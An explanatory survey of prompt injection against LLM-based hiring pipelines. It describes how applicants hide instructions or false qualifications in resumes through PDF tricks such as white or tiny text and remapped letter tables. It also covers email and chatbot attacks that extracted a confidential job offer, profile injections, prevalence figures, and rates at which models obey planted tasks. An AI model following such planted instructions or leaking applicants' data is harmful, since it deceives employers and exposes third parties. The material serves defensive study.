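# Prompt injection and data exfiltration in LLM hiring pipelines

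## What is an LLM hiring pipeline, and why can a document give it orders?

An LLM hiring pipeline is software that processes a job application in stages, from receipt to reply, using a large language model (LLM) at several of them. A language model is a program that continues text. The pipeline sends the model a prompt containing a task description and the material for the task, and the model generates an answer piece by piece. One call to a model may turn a resume into database fields, another may score the applicant against the job, and later calls may answer a recruiter's questions or write to the applicant.

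Much of the text in these prompts comes from the applicants. Barach (2026) points out in *ResumeShield*, a study of attacks on resume screeners, that the person being assessed therefore supplies the assessor's input. This does little harm when a human reads the resume, because a line at the end demanding an interview would just look odd. But a language model can't reliably tell such a line from the employer's instructions. An applicant can exploit this to get a better assessment, and someone with no interest in the job can exploit it to get data about other applicants.

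### What each stage can see

Two published systems show roughly the order in which a hiring pipeline works. *MLAR* (Younes, Walid and colleagues, 2025) describes a research prototype that uses Google's Gemini model to process 2,400 resumes at a little over five seconds each. *Narrative Privilege Escalation*, by a team of security auditors, examines the seven steps of an open-source hiring agent.

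In the first stage, intake, the open-source agent fetches mail from the employer's inbox and uses a model call to check whether each message is a job application. A parser then reads the attached PDF and returns a structured record with the applicant's name, experience, education and skills. MLAR's parser also extracts the email address and phone number, and predicts which department the resume belongs to. Every later stage works from the parser's output, so the parser can cause harm even though it needs to see only one application at a time.

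Next, the open-source agent checks the applicant's claims against the web. It searches Google, scores the profile for truthfulness, and marks it as verified if the score is above 50. This is the first step where the pipeline takes in text that anyone on the web may have written, and the first where details from a resume leave the employer's systems, as search queries.

Scoring combines the applicant's text with the employer's. In MLAR, Gemini rates the match between a resume and a job description from 0 to 100. The open-source agent's matcher receives the parsed record and the internal job offers in one prompt, which therefore contains employer text that the applicant may have no right to see. The simplest design for a resume-screening assistant considered in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) puts all the applicants'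 resumes into a single prompt.

The results go into a database, which is ordinary software and doesn't call a model. It holds candidate data, meaning everything the pipeline keeps about applicants: contact details, work histories, and often scores, interview transcripts and recruiters' notes.

A recruiter's assistant can have access to more data than any other part of the pipeline. LinkedIn sells one called Hiring Assistant, which uses agents, or models that can choose actions and use software tools. According to Computer Weekly's *LinkedIn touts agentic AI to slash recruitment time*, a supervising agent interprets the recruiter's request and starts sub-agents that query the employer's applicant tracking system, search LinkedIn profiles or write outreach messages. LeadDev, a publication for software engineers, adds that connectors to the tracking systems let the assistant review the whole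 pool of candidates and resumes. LinkedIn leaves the final choice to the recruiter and tests the product for prompt injection before release, but neither measure limits what the assistant can read.

The last step is the reply to the applicant. The open-source agent drafts an email from the matcher's report and, in the version the auditors attacked, also from the applicant's message. MLAR picks the three best resumes for each job and sends those applicants acceptance emails. Its published algorithm has no step where a person approves the emails.

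Pipelines vary a good deal in how much they may do without a person. In *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, Zhao and Wei (2026) sort recruitment systems by the highest permission each has: to observe, recommend, prepare an outside action for approval, or execute one. Of the 40 works they coded, 27 stop at recommending and only two execute. They chose the works by hand, so the counts are weak evidence about the market. Perhaps more telling, none of the 40 directly evaluated privacy.

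### One sequence of tokens

A model receives a prompt as one sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words converted to numbers. The sequence has no separate fields for instructions and evidence. The open-source agent's parser, for example, uses a simple prompt that consists of a one-line request to extract information, followed directly by the text of the resume.

Databases have a similar weakness, called SQL injection. If a program builds an SQL query by pasting in a visitor's text, the database may run a command contained in that text. The fix is to pass the query and the text separately, so that the database never reads the text as a command. Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, wanted the same separation for language models, but added in April 2023 that it looked extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to build on their current architecture. *Prompt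 injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that the fix does not carry over because a model, unlike a database, does not process commands and data separately and only predicts the next token from the tokens so far.

Chat models do get some structure, however. Before a conversation reaches the model, software wraps each message in special tokens and a label for its role: the system (the developer's standing instructions), the user, the assistant (the model itself), or a tool that has fetched outside material. Developers train models to rank these roles, so that a user's request outweighs anything in a fetched document. An outsider cannot produce a genuine special token by typing its name, because the software converts typed look-alikes into ordinary text. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026) note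 in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* that a very small network could find the true source of any message by looking back to the last special token.

Current models do not reliably work that way. Edelman and colleagues trace the failure to training. In ordinary conversations, user messages read like requests and tool outputs read like data, so a model that relies on tone, or on anything resembling a marker, is right almost every time. Training therefore does little to favor the one rule that would still work under attack. They gave models small office tasks, such as reading an email and then making a calendar entry, and placed a second task inside the fetched material, written to look like a message from the user. The models carried out the planted task more than 95% of the time, except for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which did so 72.5% of the time.

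Another test used malicious tasks from AgentDojo, a standard set of simulated workplaces for agents. Claude Opus 5 carried them out at nearly the same rate whether the user asked for them (28.6%) or the request arrived inside a tool's output (29.7%). Edelman and colleagues let their attacker insert any characters, so a pipeline that strips suspicious characters would be harder to attack than these figures suggest.

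In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) wrapped identical passages of web text in different role labels and trained a simple classifier to recover the label from the model's internal activity. Because the passages were the same, the classifier could learn only the labels' effect on that activity. They then ran it on a short conversation about gardening that included passages of the model's own reasoning. The classifier gave those passages an average probability of 85% of being reasoning when the labels were correct, 83% when there were no labels, and 85% when the whole conversation was labelled as the user's. Style alone had the same effect on the model's internal activity as the label, and when the two conflicted, the classifier's result matched the style.

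In a separate experiment, Ye and colleagues made 1,000 attempts to get an agent to send out secret data. The success rate was 2% for attempts whose planted text least resembled trusted text, as measured by the classifier, and 70% for those whose text resembled it most.

The two groups disagree about how much style matters. Ye and colleagues consider it the main factor, while Edelman and colleagues find that models combine style with structural cues, real or forged, in proportions that vary by model. Either way, the role label is one clue among several, and an attacker can forge the others. In many pipelines, the label would not help even a perfectly trained model, because the developer has put the employer's request and the resume in the same message.

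Barach divides a prompt into a region *I*, which holds the operator's instructions, and a region *D*, which holds the candidate's material, and says that an injection requires some of the candidate's text to end up in *I*. That fits a pipeline that simply pastes the resume after the request. But the experiments on roles suggest that the condition is too narrow, because the model may act on text in *D* as if it were in *I*, even when the text is correctly labelled.

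### Direct injection, indirect injection and exfiltration

Prompt injection means placing text in a model's input so that the model departs from the task its operator set. Willison named the attack in September 2022, after the engineer Riley Goodside showed that a line inside a text for translation could replace the translation task. In direct prompt injection, the model's own user types in the text. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) described the indirect form, in which the attacker, without using the system, plants the text in material that the model will later process for someone else.

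A resume with hidden instructions is a clear case of indirect injection. In David C's example, a recruiter's software asks a model to score a CV, and hidden text in the CV gets the model to approve it. An applicant who talks to an employer's screening chatbot is a user, so an attack there is direct. Emails are harder to classify. The auditors of the open-source agent called their attack through the body of an email direct, but Greshake and colleagues' definition treats an email from a stranger as outside material, which would make the attack indirect. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues drop the distinction. In hiring, it remains useful mainly as a reminder that the recruiter using the software may be entirely honest.

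Data exfiltration means moving data out of a system to someone not entitled to it. Greshake and colleagues foresaw it in assistants that can read email, access personal data and send email, much as the later stages of a hiring pipeline can. David C compares such a system to a "confused deputy", the security engineer's term for a privileged program that someone without its privileges tricks into acting for them. A hiring pipeline can open the employer's database and send email from its address, which an applicant cannot do.

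### Two attackers

The first attacker is an applicant who wants a better verdict. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, assume that this person controls everything in the PDF, including the position, size and colour of each piece of text, and knows in general terms that employers use automated screening. The applicant cannot see the prompts or the parsing rules and cannot query the system. The only feedback is an invitation or a rejection, and either may have had other causes. Barach adds that, unlike in most prompt injection, a recruiter may open the file, so the text has to reach the model without a human reader noticing it. An applicant may also try to hurt competitors, since Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that when a model reads several resumes together, one of them can disparage the rest.

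The second attacker is an outsider who applies only to obtain data. This person has the same control over the document as the first attacker, but can also apply under invented names, as often as the employer's system allows, and vary the text each time. An outsider using an invented name doesn't risk losing the job if caught, as a real applicant does. The outsider also sees more, because the attack is meant to return something, such as the wording of a reply or a request to a web server the attacker runs. If the employer uses open-source software, the attacker can read the prompts too. The auditors were able to do this, and they got the agent to email them a confidential job offer.

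An outsider who wants other people's data has to get the planted text to take effect at a stage that has access to that data and some way to send it. A parser that processes only one resume has nobody else's details to leak. In a pipeline like MLAR, which emails only the top three applicants for each job, an outsider hoping to receive the data by email would also need a high score first.

### An employer with 400 applicants

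Suppose an employer advertises for a payroll analyst and receives 400 applications. Its pipeline has five stages. The applicant database is ordinary software, and the other four stages call a language model. The permission levels in the table come from Zhao and Wei, who apply them to whole systems rather than single stages.

| Stage | Inputs | Outputs | Permissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parser | One resume and the email it came with | A record with name, contact details, work history, skills and a short summary | Observe: creates that applicant's record |
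| Scorer | One record, the job advertisement, the employer's private scoring criteria | A score from 0 to 100 and a written reason | Recommend: adds to the same record |
| Applicant database | Records and scores, plus interview transcripts and recruiters' notes | Search results | Stores all 400 records and releases any of them to the assistant |
| Recruiter's assistant | The recruiter's questions, any of the 400 records, web pages | Answers, shortlists, draft emails | Prepare: searches the whole database, fetches web pages, passes drafts to the mailer |
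| Mailer | The applicant's email, record and score, or a draft from the assistant | An email | Execute: writes to any address and sends routine replies without approval |

A recruiter decides whom to interview, and no stage of the pipeline can hire anyone. But an applicant who uploads a single document gives the parser text to read, and any of that text that stays in the record can also reach the scorer, the assistant and the mailer. The scorer processes it alongside the employer's private criteria, and the assistant may process it alongside the records of the other 399 applicants.

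## How do instructions get in through resumes, messages and transcripts?

Applicants can get text into a hiring pipeline through a resume, an email, a chat or an interview, and people who never applied can do it through a public profile. Researchers have studied resumes most. An applicant who puts instructions in a resume has to hide them from any recruiter who opens the file, and the PDF format makes that easy.

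### One file, two readings

A PDF page is a list of drawing commands. Some commands give the codes of characters to draw, and others set the font, position and colour. To display the page, a viewer finds the shape that the font assigns to each code and paints it. A text extractor, the software that gets the words out of the file for the parser, instead looks up which letter each code stands for, usually in a separate table inside the file. Liu and Ming (2026) point out in *What Users See Is Not What Models Read* that the PDF standard does not require the displayed and extracted text to match. The separation has good uses, such as letting people search or copy from a document when its font has an unusual encoding.

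A resume can contain an instruction in white text on a white page, and an extractor that ignores colour returns it just as it would black text. Thienpreecha and Subramanian (2026) add in *CrackedPDFs* that extraction can discard the colours, coordinates and fonts that show a human reader could not see the instruction. The model then receives the instruction as plain text, like the rest of the resume.

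Liu and Ming found 25 ways to make a PDF's extracted text differ from its visible text and tested them on 16 PDF programs. Each method worked on at least one program. Adobe Acrobat did best of the ten programs that both display and extract text, but the text it extracted still differed from the text it displayed in nine cases. PyPDF and PDFMiner, two Python libraries, extracted all the invisible text.

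Liu and Ming then sent test files to seven commercial AI services, using the models available in March 2026. Depending on the service, between 12 and 21 of the 25 tricks got false content into the answers. They counted a trick as working if it succeeded at least once in ten tries, but most of those that worked did so at least eight times. With the tricks removed from the files, the false content never appeared in 1,260 runs. They planted claims and wrong answers but no instructions, so the results show how often planted text gets through, but not whether a model would obey planted instructions.

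Some tricks need no hidden text. A PDF's letter table can map the code drawn as "R" to "A", so the extracted words differ from those visible on the page. A PDF can also store its text in any order, and some extractors follow the stored order even when it makes no sense on the page. This could scramble a two-column resume even if the applicant meant no harm.

### Colour, size, position, layer and metadata

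Zhang and colleagues studied nearly 200,000 resumes from the recruiting company hireEZ, and their threat model lists four ways to hide text in a PDF:

- **Colour:** the text matches the background or comes close to it.
- **Size:** the letters are about one point high or smaller, too small for a person to notice.
- **Position:** the text lies outside the edges of the page or behind something else.
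- **Layer:** the file's internal layers contain text that extractors read but viewers do not display.

These methods of hiding instructions require only an ordinary PDF editor, and applicants seem to prefer the easiest ones. *Understanding and Defending Against Resume-Based Prompt Injections in HR AI* (Akdemir and Levy, 2025) describes resumes found on the job site Indeed with hidden instructions, all in very small white type. Such text stays hidden only until someone changes the formatting. According to The Star's *Recruiters use AI to scan resumes. Applicants are trying to trick it* (2025), a British recruiter noticed a white line addressed to ChatGPT because he had turned all the resume's text black for review.

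A PDF also has metadata, such as title, author and keywords, that does not appear on the page. The law firm Mintz, in *AI Prompt Injections*, says applicants might hide instructions there but gives no actual case. Thienpreecha and Subramanian include metadata in their map of attacks but not in the test files they built. Instructions in metadata can affect the model only if the pipeline passes the metadata to it along with the page text, and many pipelines have no reason to.

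*AI Security Beyond Core Domains* (Mu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses "metadata" differently, to mean profile fields such as the applicant's name, current job and location. Text in these fields is much more likely to reach the model because the parser is supposed to keep them.

Word files can also hide text. *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models* (2026) describes a Word report with two false claims that don't appear in the default view: a security certification in Word's hidden-text format and a vendor approval in an image's alternative text, the description meant for people who cannot see the image. Two common extractors returned the hidden certification as ordinary content. Extractors also drop visible text in headers, footers and text boxes, so a phone number in a resume's header may be lost.

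Hidden text in a resume doesn't prove that the applicant meant to cheat. *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools* (Kingery, 2026), a Duke University article about the hireEZ study, reports that free templates for hidden prompts circulate online. One of the study's authors told Duke that some applicants may have used a template without knowing what it contained.

### Orders and false evidence

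Zhang and colleagues divide hidden text into instruction injection, which gives the model an order, and data injection, which contains only material about qualifications. Their four instruction types come from earlier research, and they worked out their five data types from the resumes.

| Kind | Type | What the hidden text contains |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction injection | Naive | A bare order, such as to hire the applicant |
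| Instruction injection | Context-ignoring | An order to disregard the task so far, usually with a favourable verdict attached |
| Instruction injection | Fake completion | A false sign that the screening is over and the applicant has passed |
| Instruction injection | Combined | Two or more of these techniques together |
| Data injection | Skills | Lists of tools, technologies or competencies |
| Data injection | Experience | Invented jobs or achievements |
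| Data injection | Job requirements | Passages copied from the job advertisement |
| Data injection | Education | Degrees, certificates or other credentials |
| Data injection | Mixed | Several kinds of data together |

Fake completion is usually more elaborate in research than in resumes. *CleanBase* (2026) describes an attacker who first imitates a finished answer, so that the model treats its task as done, and then adds a new instruction. The example from a real resume is just a short note approving the applicant for the next step. Researchers have also used algorithms to tune near-meaningless strings of text against a particular model, but Zhang and colleagues found none in the resumes.

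Some injected instructions are subtler than the four types suggest. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), an audit of hiring systems, covers demands for a favourable result, claims that someone in authority has waived a requirement, and instructions that lower the standard of evidence. An example of the last kind is an instruction to accept related experience as proof of a mandatory qualification. It doesn't mention the result, so it could be mistaken for a note on procedure.

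Mu and colleagues also tested hidden text claiming that the employer had relaxed the job's requirements. That is false information about the job, which doesn't fit well into either half of the table. Ordinary boasting is another borderline case. *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models* (2026) found that even minimal self-promotional text could influence candidates' rankings.

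Zhang and colleagues count data injection as prompt injection, but Mintz does not. Mintz has a point, because a model that gives credit for an invented certificate is still doing the task its operator set, only with false evidence. The distinction matters for defence because training a model to ignore instructions in documents would not stop it from accepting a false list of skills.

Data injection also works on software without a language model. A keyword matcher extracts the text of a resume and looks for terms from the job advertisement, regardless of their colour. An applicant who copies the advertisement into a resume in white type therefore matches nearly every term. Zhang and colleagues found hidden skills and job-related text in resumes from 2019, before screening with language models became common. Securelist's *What is prompt injection?*, from the security company Kaspersky, mentions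 anecdotal evidence of a simpler version, in which applicants added the name of a prestigious school in invisible type.

Newer pipelines often keep a keyword filter after the parser. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this helps explain why more than 90% of the injected resumes they detected contained only data. A parser may discard an instruction to hire someone because it has no field for it, but it will put an invented skill in the skills field with the real ones. In the payroll example, a hidden mention of the right accounting software could enter the record and raise the score without any model departing from the employer's instructions. However, parsing does not reliably remove injected instructions. Akdemir and Levy's real examples came from the summary and skills fields of resumes.

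### Emails and chats

An attacker doesn't need to hide text in an email if software answers it before a person reads it. *Narrative Privilege Escalation* describes an email attack on the open-source hiring agent after its developers had strengthened its handling of PDFs. The auditors sent a short, polite application in French and asked for the exact text of the job offer in the reply, claiming they needed it to identify the advertisement. The agent, which drafted its replies partly from the applicant's message, sent back the confidential offer.

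The auditors also easily got the message accepted as a job application by including the typical signs the intake model relied on, such as dates, a phone number and an email address. The polite wording is perhaps the most worrying part, because the request contained no order to ignore anything and would not have looked odd to a person. In the payroll example, the mailer receives emails directly, so an order in an email, unlike one in a resume, doesn't have to pass through the parser and scorer intact.

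An applicant can inject instructions even more directly through a screening chatbot, because each typed answer becomes part of the model's prompt. Often no person reads the answer before the chatbot replies, so the applicant doesn't need to hide the instructions. A recruiter may read the conversation later, but by then the chatbot has already acted on the answer.

*CoMAI* (2026) presents a multi-agent interviewing system and tests how often AI interviewers withstand injection attempts. A plain language model acting as interviewer withstood none, and a product called AI-Interviewer-Bot v3 withstood 28%. The developers of a competing system ran this comparison, so the figures need independent confirmation.

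A similar experiment with school essays suggests how much an instruction inside a written answer could affect its score. In *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026), researchers injected a prompt into essays and had a language model grade them. The grades rose by an average of 6.43 points on a 27-point scale, and by 16 points at most. The grading prompt had no protection against injection, whereas an employer's chatbot might.

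### Transcribed interviews

When software transcribes an interview for a model to assess, an applicant could say an instruction aloud and have it end up in the model's prompt. Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026) report in *A Brave New World of Hiring* that online interviews with no interviewer present are replacing face-to-face ones, and that algorithms now commonly assess the answers. A writer for The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described one such interview, in which an AI-generated face asked three questions and allowed about two minutes for each answer. In *Towards Smarter Hiring* (2025), researchers had language models read transcripts of spoken interviews and score each criterion from 0 to 5.

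There is little evidence that an applicant could control an agent by speaking an order that software then transcribes. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) reports the closest experiment, in which researchers trained speech-recognition models to add an order for a bank transfer whenever they transcribed a particular person's voice. All four agents that processed the transcripts made harmful transfers in some cases. This is good evidence that an agent may obey an order in a transcript. But the attacker had tampered with the speech model, which an applicant normally can't do, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when someone just speaks an order to ordinary software.

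*Piggybacking on Perception* (2026), a study of attacks through sound, reports that spoken injections are easy for human listeners to notice and ineffective in noisy surroundings. These weaknesses matter little when the applicant is in a quiet room and nobody listens to the recording.

### Public profiles

Recruiting agents also read text from people who haven't applied for a job. Cameron Mattis, an executive at Stripe, added a line to his LinkedIn profile asking any language model that read it to include a flan recipe in its message to him. The Daily Dot's *Can't believe this actually works* reported in October 2025 that he then got an email from a recruiter that included one. He had put code-like tags around the request, but later said that they weren't valid code and that models don't need such formatting.

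The evidence for the incident is Mattis's screenshots and his statement that the recruiter admitted it was real. Midwest Frontier AI's *Hiring With AI?* traced the sender's email domain to an AI headhunting company and concluded that an agent had probably written the email without a person checking it. That is plausible, though the domain can't show whether anyone checked the email before it was sent. Mattis thought the recruiter had taken his email address from somewhere other than LinkedIn. If so, text on one site changed a message that the system sent through a different channel.

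Tom's Hardware's *LinkedIn user hides AI prompt injection in bio* describes a second case. A software developer used the "About" section of a LinkedIn profile to ask for messages in Old English that addressed the developer as "My Lord". A recruiter then sent a message in that style.

Both requests were jokes, but people with other aims could insert instructions the same way. In *AI Recruiting Engine* (2026), the security company Snyk warned about a ready-made set of instructions for recruiting agents because it tells them to research candidates on LinkedIn, GitHub and other sites with user-written content. In the payroll example, the recruiter's assistant could fetch such a page, which would put text from someone who never applied in the same prompt as the applicants' data.

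## How common are these attacks, and what do the attackers want?

About one resume in a hundred contains hidden text meant to influence screening software, according to the first large measurement, presented at the USENIX Security Symposium in August 2026. Zhang and colleagues ran a detector over 196,682 resumes from hireEZ and flagged 2,030. The detector flagged 1.19% of the 83,277 resumes from a product that matches applicants to jobs, which date from July 2024 to November 2025. It flagged 0.91% of the 113,405 from several employers' applicant tracking systems, which go back to July 2019.

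Data injection made up 90.5% of the flagged resumes in the matching product and 95.7% in the tracking systems, so instructions to the model were very rare. The percentages imply that roughly 140 resumes, or one in 1,400, contained such instructions. Around 60% of the instructions combined several techniques. The payroll employer with 400 applicants could expect four or five resumes with hidden text, but would see an instruction to the model in perhaps every second vacancy, even at the higher of the two rates.

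The true rate could be a little under the 1% that Zhang and colleagues report, or well above it. They call their figure a conservative lower bound because the detector may miss some cases, but that is too confident. Their manual checks suggest that about 14% of the flags were wrong, which would bring the rate just below 0.9%. They also checked 100 resumes that two detectors had passed and found nothing hidden, but a sample that small could easily miss a problem affecting one resume in a hundred. The detector looks for tiny, faint or invisible lettering, so it would probably pass a PDF whose letter table turns clearly visible words into different ones.

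### A falling rate and a rising count

In the tracking systems, the share of flagged resumes stayed between 0.6% and 0.8% from late 2019 to the end of 2023. It rose to about 1.2% in 2024, then fell to 0.67% in the second half of 2025. The matching product's rate also fell, from around 1.5% in mid-2024 to about 1.0% in late 2025. Zhang and colleagues suspect that publicity about prompt injection caused the rise and that applicants' fear of getting caught caused the fall, but they tested neither idea. In their abstract, they report a noticeable increase over the past one to two years, which fits 2024 but not 2025.

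In Duke University's article about the study, Kingery writes that "the numbers rose sevenfold between July 2024 and November 2025", although the matching product's rate fell over the same months. The sevenfold rise most likely refers to the number of injected resumes, not their share. Zhang and colleagues estimated that number by multiplying each month's rate by the total number of resumes the product received that month. If the rate fell by a third while the number of injected resumes rose sevenfold, the total number of resumes must have grown about tenfold.

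Some of that growth may come from people sending more applications and from hireEZ gaining customers, neither of which would make a given resume more likely to contain hidden text. Neil Gong, who co-wrote the study, told Duke that he was surprised by how quickly the tactic was spreading, but the rates for 2025 don't support his impression. The count still matters to reviewers, who have seven times as many flagged resumes to check.

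Orders to the model may be a partial exception. They appeared in about one resume in 900 in the matching product, whose resumes are all recent, and in one in 2,500 in the older tracking-system collection. Zhang and colleagues read this as a sign that such orders may be becoming more common. The evidence is weak because the two collections also differ in where their resumes came from.

### Which applicants do it

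Differences between groups of applicants were small. In the matching product, the rate was 1.26% for people with master's degrees and 1.07% for those with bachelor's degrees, and the tracking systems had a similar gap. People with PhDs had a rate just under 0.6% in both collections, but those two figures are based on only 12 flagged resumes. Entry-level applicants and executives had above-average rates, and managers had the lowest. Rates were somewhat higher in Asia and Europe than in North America.

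The technology industry had by far the most flagged resumes, 459 across the two collections, but mainly because it has so many applicants, and its rate was close to average. Marketing and project management had higher rates in both collections. Entertainment and real estate seemed to have even higher rates, but with 13 or fewer flagged resumes per collection, that could easily be chance. An employer could not use any of these figures to decide whose resume to check, and Zhang and colleagues warn against prejudging applicants by group.

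### Why other figures are so much higher

Fortune (2025) reported that 41% of US job seekers admit to using prompt injections. The figure comes from a survey by Greenhouse, a company that sells hiring software, which published it in Greenhouse's *An AI Trust Crisis* (2025). Another widely quoted figure, 10% of resumes, comes from Max Leaming, who leads data analytics at the staffing firm ManpowerGroup. Leaming gave it to The New York Times for the article reprinted by The Star, and later that month qualified it in an interview with Dodds (2025), in *Can AI ‘prompt-injections’ actually help you land a job interview?*

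| Origin of the figure | What it counts | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Resumes with hidden text that looks like an attempt to influence screening | About 1% |
| Greenhouse's estimate, in The Star | Resumes with a trick in them, first half of 2025 | 1% |
| ManpowerGroup, in Dodds | Resumes with hidden text, among those scanned by one AI system | About 10% |
| Greenhouse survey | US hiring managers who have caught hidden prompts in resumes | 22% |
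| Greenhouse survey | US job seekers who admit to using hidden text | 41% |

The same company produced both the 1% estimate and the 41% survey result. The survey counts people and the estimate counts resumes, so an applicant who hid text in one application out of a hundred is a "yes" in the survey but barely affects the estimate. This explains part of the gap, but probably not all of it. If people who hide text apply as often as those who don't, they would have to hide it in about one application in forty on average for both figures to be right. The Star gives numbers for only one user, a recent graduate who used hidden prompts in roughly 30 of 90 applications.

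The wording of the survey question may account for much of the rest. Greenhouse describes the practice as "hidden text designed to bypass AI filters", but its announcement omits the question the 1,200 job seekers answered. Some may have said yes because they had copied keywords from an advertisement into the visible part of a resume, or asked ChatGPT to write one that would get past the software. The announcement also omits how Greenhouse found its respondents. Greenhouse promotes identity checks as one way to fight fraud, so a high figure suits its business. hireEZ has a similar interest because it has built the study's detectors into its product, but its method is public and other researchers can run it on other resumes.

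The 22% figure for hiring managers is consistent with a low rate of hidden text. If one resume in a hundred has hidden text, a manager who receives 100 resumes has about a 63% chance of getting at least one, though most managers would never notice. A recruiter at the e-commerce company Commercetools told the Times that she finds hidden text almost every week. That also fits a 1% rate if she handles a hundred or more resumes a week.

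ManpowerGroup's 10% figure is harder to explain. Leaming counts hidden text, while Zhang and colleagues excluded text that seemed accidental, such as decorative lettering or watermark fragments left by conversion software. But even before excluding anything, they flagged only about 2% of resumes in a first, purely visual check. The difference in definition could therefore at most double their figure, unless ManpowerGroup's test for hidden text is much looser.

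The rate also depends on which resumes are counted. Leaming told Dodds that the 10% applied to resumes scanned by a new system called Sophie, and that hidden text probably appeared in a "single digit percentage" of all the firm's resumes. Leaming also suggested that recruiters or services that send out resumes might be adding the text, since recruiters can earn money from a successful application. If so, a staffing firm that gets many resumes through such intermediaries would see more hidden text than an employer that gets them directly from applicants.

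About 1% of resumes contain hidden text, according to Zhang and colleagues. This is the best available figure because they published their method and checked some of the results by hand. There is no comparably good figure for the share of applicants who have ever tried hiding text.

### What applicants want

Applicants who have talked about the tactic mostly wanted to get past the software and reach a person. Tom Oliver, a 23-year-old who got the idea from TikTok, told the Times that an applicant just needs "that first chance" and that there was nothing wrong with the tactic. Fame Razak, a consultant in London, argued that if agencies could use AI to screen resumes, applicants could use it too.

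The instructions that recruiters have found are consistent with applicants trying to get hired. According to The Star, one resume that got through ManpowerGroup's checks contained an instruction to always rank a particular applicant first. Another applicant put more than 120 lines of code in the file data of a headshot. People Matters, citing Business Insider, describes an application for a legal compliance job that included about 1,500 characters of white text directing AI systems to disregard their earlier commands and rate the applicant favourably.

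All the examples that Zhang and colleagues give are also attempts to win a job, but they were not looking for data theft. They defined the attacker as an applicant seeking a better result, and their labels for orders describe the technique, not the aim. An order to send out other applicants' records could therefore be among those labeled "naive". That seems unlikely, because it would probably have stood out in a sample of only about 140 orders. The study also covers only PDFs, so it would miss a thief who sent an email instead of a resume, as the auditors of the open-source hiring agent did.

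### Data theft on the open web

Outside hiring, there is some evidence of people planting instructions to steal data, because researchers can search public web pages for such instructions. Google searched several versions of Common Crawl, a public archive with two to three billion pages in each monthly snapshot. Its researchers looked for phrases typical of prompt injections, had Gemini sort the matches, and reviewed the results by hand. Most of the injections were pranks, attempts to promote a business, instructions for AI summaries, or efforts to keep AI agents away.

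Only a few of the injections tried to steal data, and these were crude. The one example Google shows was a website author's experiment. Google saw no significant use of the more advanced data-theft methods security researchers published in 2025. Malicious injections, which also include attempts to delete files, rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google doesn't say how many there were, so the increase could be only a few pages.

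*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) reports 12,075 injections in half of one Common Crawl snapshot. They appeared on 9,676 of 1.2 billion pages, or one page in about 124,000. By that measure, a resume is nearly 90 times as likely as a web page to contain a hidden instruction. The comparison is rough because the study relied on a list of known phrases to find injections on web pages.

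Website operators placed about 80% of the injections themselves, often to disrupt AI visitors. The most common template was just a request for random numbers. The main aims the researchers report are disruption, protecting a site's content, detecting AI visitors and improving someone's reputation. Theft is not among them, although the search terms included phrases for extracting information from a model's prompt. The researchers also found hiring systems among the targets.

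Two security companies sound more alarmed. In *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, Sewani describes ten injections that Forcepoint found on live websites. Sewani concludes that attackers are actively using the technique, but reports no victims. One injection contained instructions to provide a secret API key, a credential that gives a program access to a service. But the same text included an instruction not to reveal "the flag", the usual name for the hidden answer in a hacking exercise, so the page may well have been a puzzle. Others contained instructions to arrange a $5,000 payment or delete files, and one to write a poem about corn.

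*Fooling AI Agents*, by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, lists leaking sensitive information among the aims of attacks observed on malicious websites. Unit 42 rates attacks by the harm they could do if they worked, and puts manipulating a hiring decision at medium severity, below fraud and large-scale attacks on private data. Its most detailed case is a scam ad with hidden text meant to get the ad past an AI reviewer. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case of such an attack succeeding against a real reviewing system.

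These findings are weak evidence of how often anyone tries to steal data from a hiring pipeline, because resumes and emails to employers are not on the open web. Google also notes that Common Crawl leaves out most social media, including LinkedIn. The incentives differ too. Someone who plants instructions on a web page has to hope that an agent with access to something valuable will visit. A job applicant can expect the employer's software to process the application, and may guess that the software can also access other applicants' records.

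None of these studies reports a real applicant trying to take other people's records. The auditors showed that theft from a hiring agent is possible when they obtained a confidential job offer while testing the software. The lack of known cases is only mildly reassuring, since an employer might not notice a theft that looked like a routine reply, and might not want to publicise one it did notice. Google expects attacks on AI systems to become more common and more sophisticated, because the systems can now do more and attackers can use their own agents to cut costs.

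## How far can a resume change the model's verdict?

Hidden text in a resume may improve an applicant's rating almost every time or almost never, depending on its wording, the model and the employer's prompt. The evidence comes from researchers' offline tests, not from attacks on employers' live systems.

### Four kinds of text in four places

Mu and colleagues published the broadest comparison of attack types in December 2025. They collected 1,000 LinkedIn profiles and 1,000 job advertisements from 14 fields, matched profiles to similar jobs, and drew 150 pairs at random. A model rated each pair as no match, a potential match or a strong match, first with the original profile and then with the attack text added. An attack succeeded if the rating went up.

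Mu and colleagues added four kinds of text to resumes: a one-line order to treat the applicant as a strong match, a list of keywords from the job advertisement, an invented job built from the same keywords, and false notices that the employer had relaxed the requirements. They tested nine models, three of them at two levels of reasoning (the intermediate working a model writes before it answers). The table gives the success rates without any defence, averaged over four positions in the resume.

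| Model and setting | Order | Keywords | Invented job | False notices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, reasoning on | 23.3% | 14.3% | 32.8% | 67.7% |
| Qwen3 8B, reasoning off | 32.5% | 22.5% | 46.2% | 81.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.9% | 9.2% | 26.8% | 49.0% |
| DeepSeek R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 29.9% | 18.5% | 38.0% | 52.9% |
| GPT OSS 120B, low reasoning | 16.2% | 8.5% | 21.3% | 74.1% |
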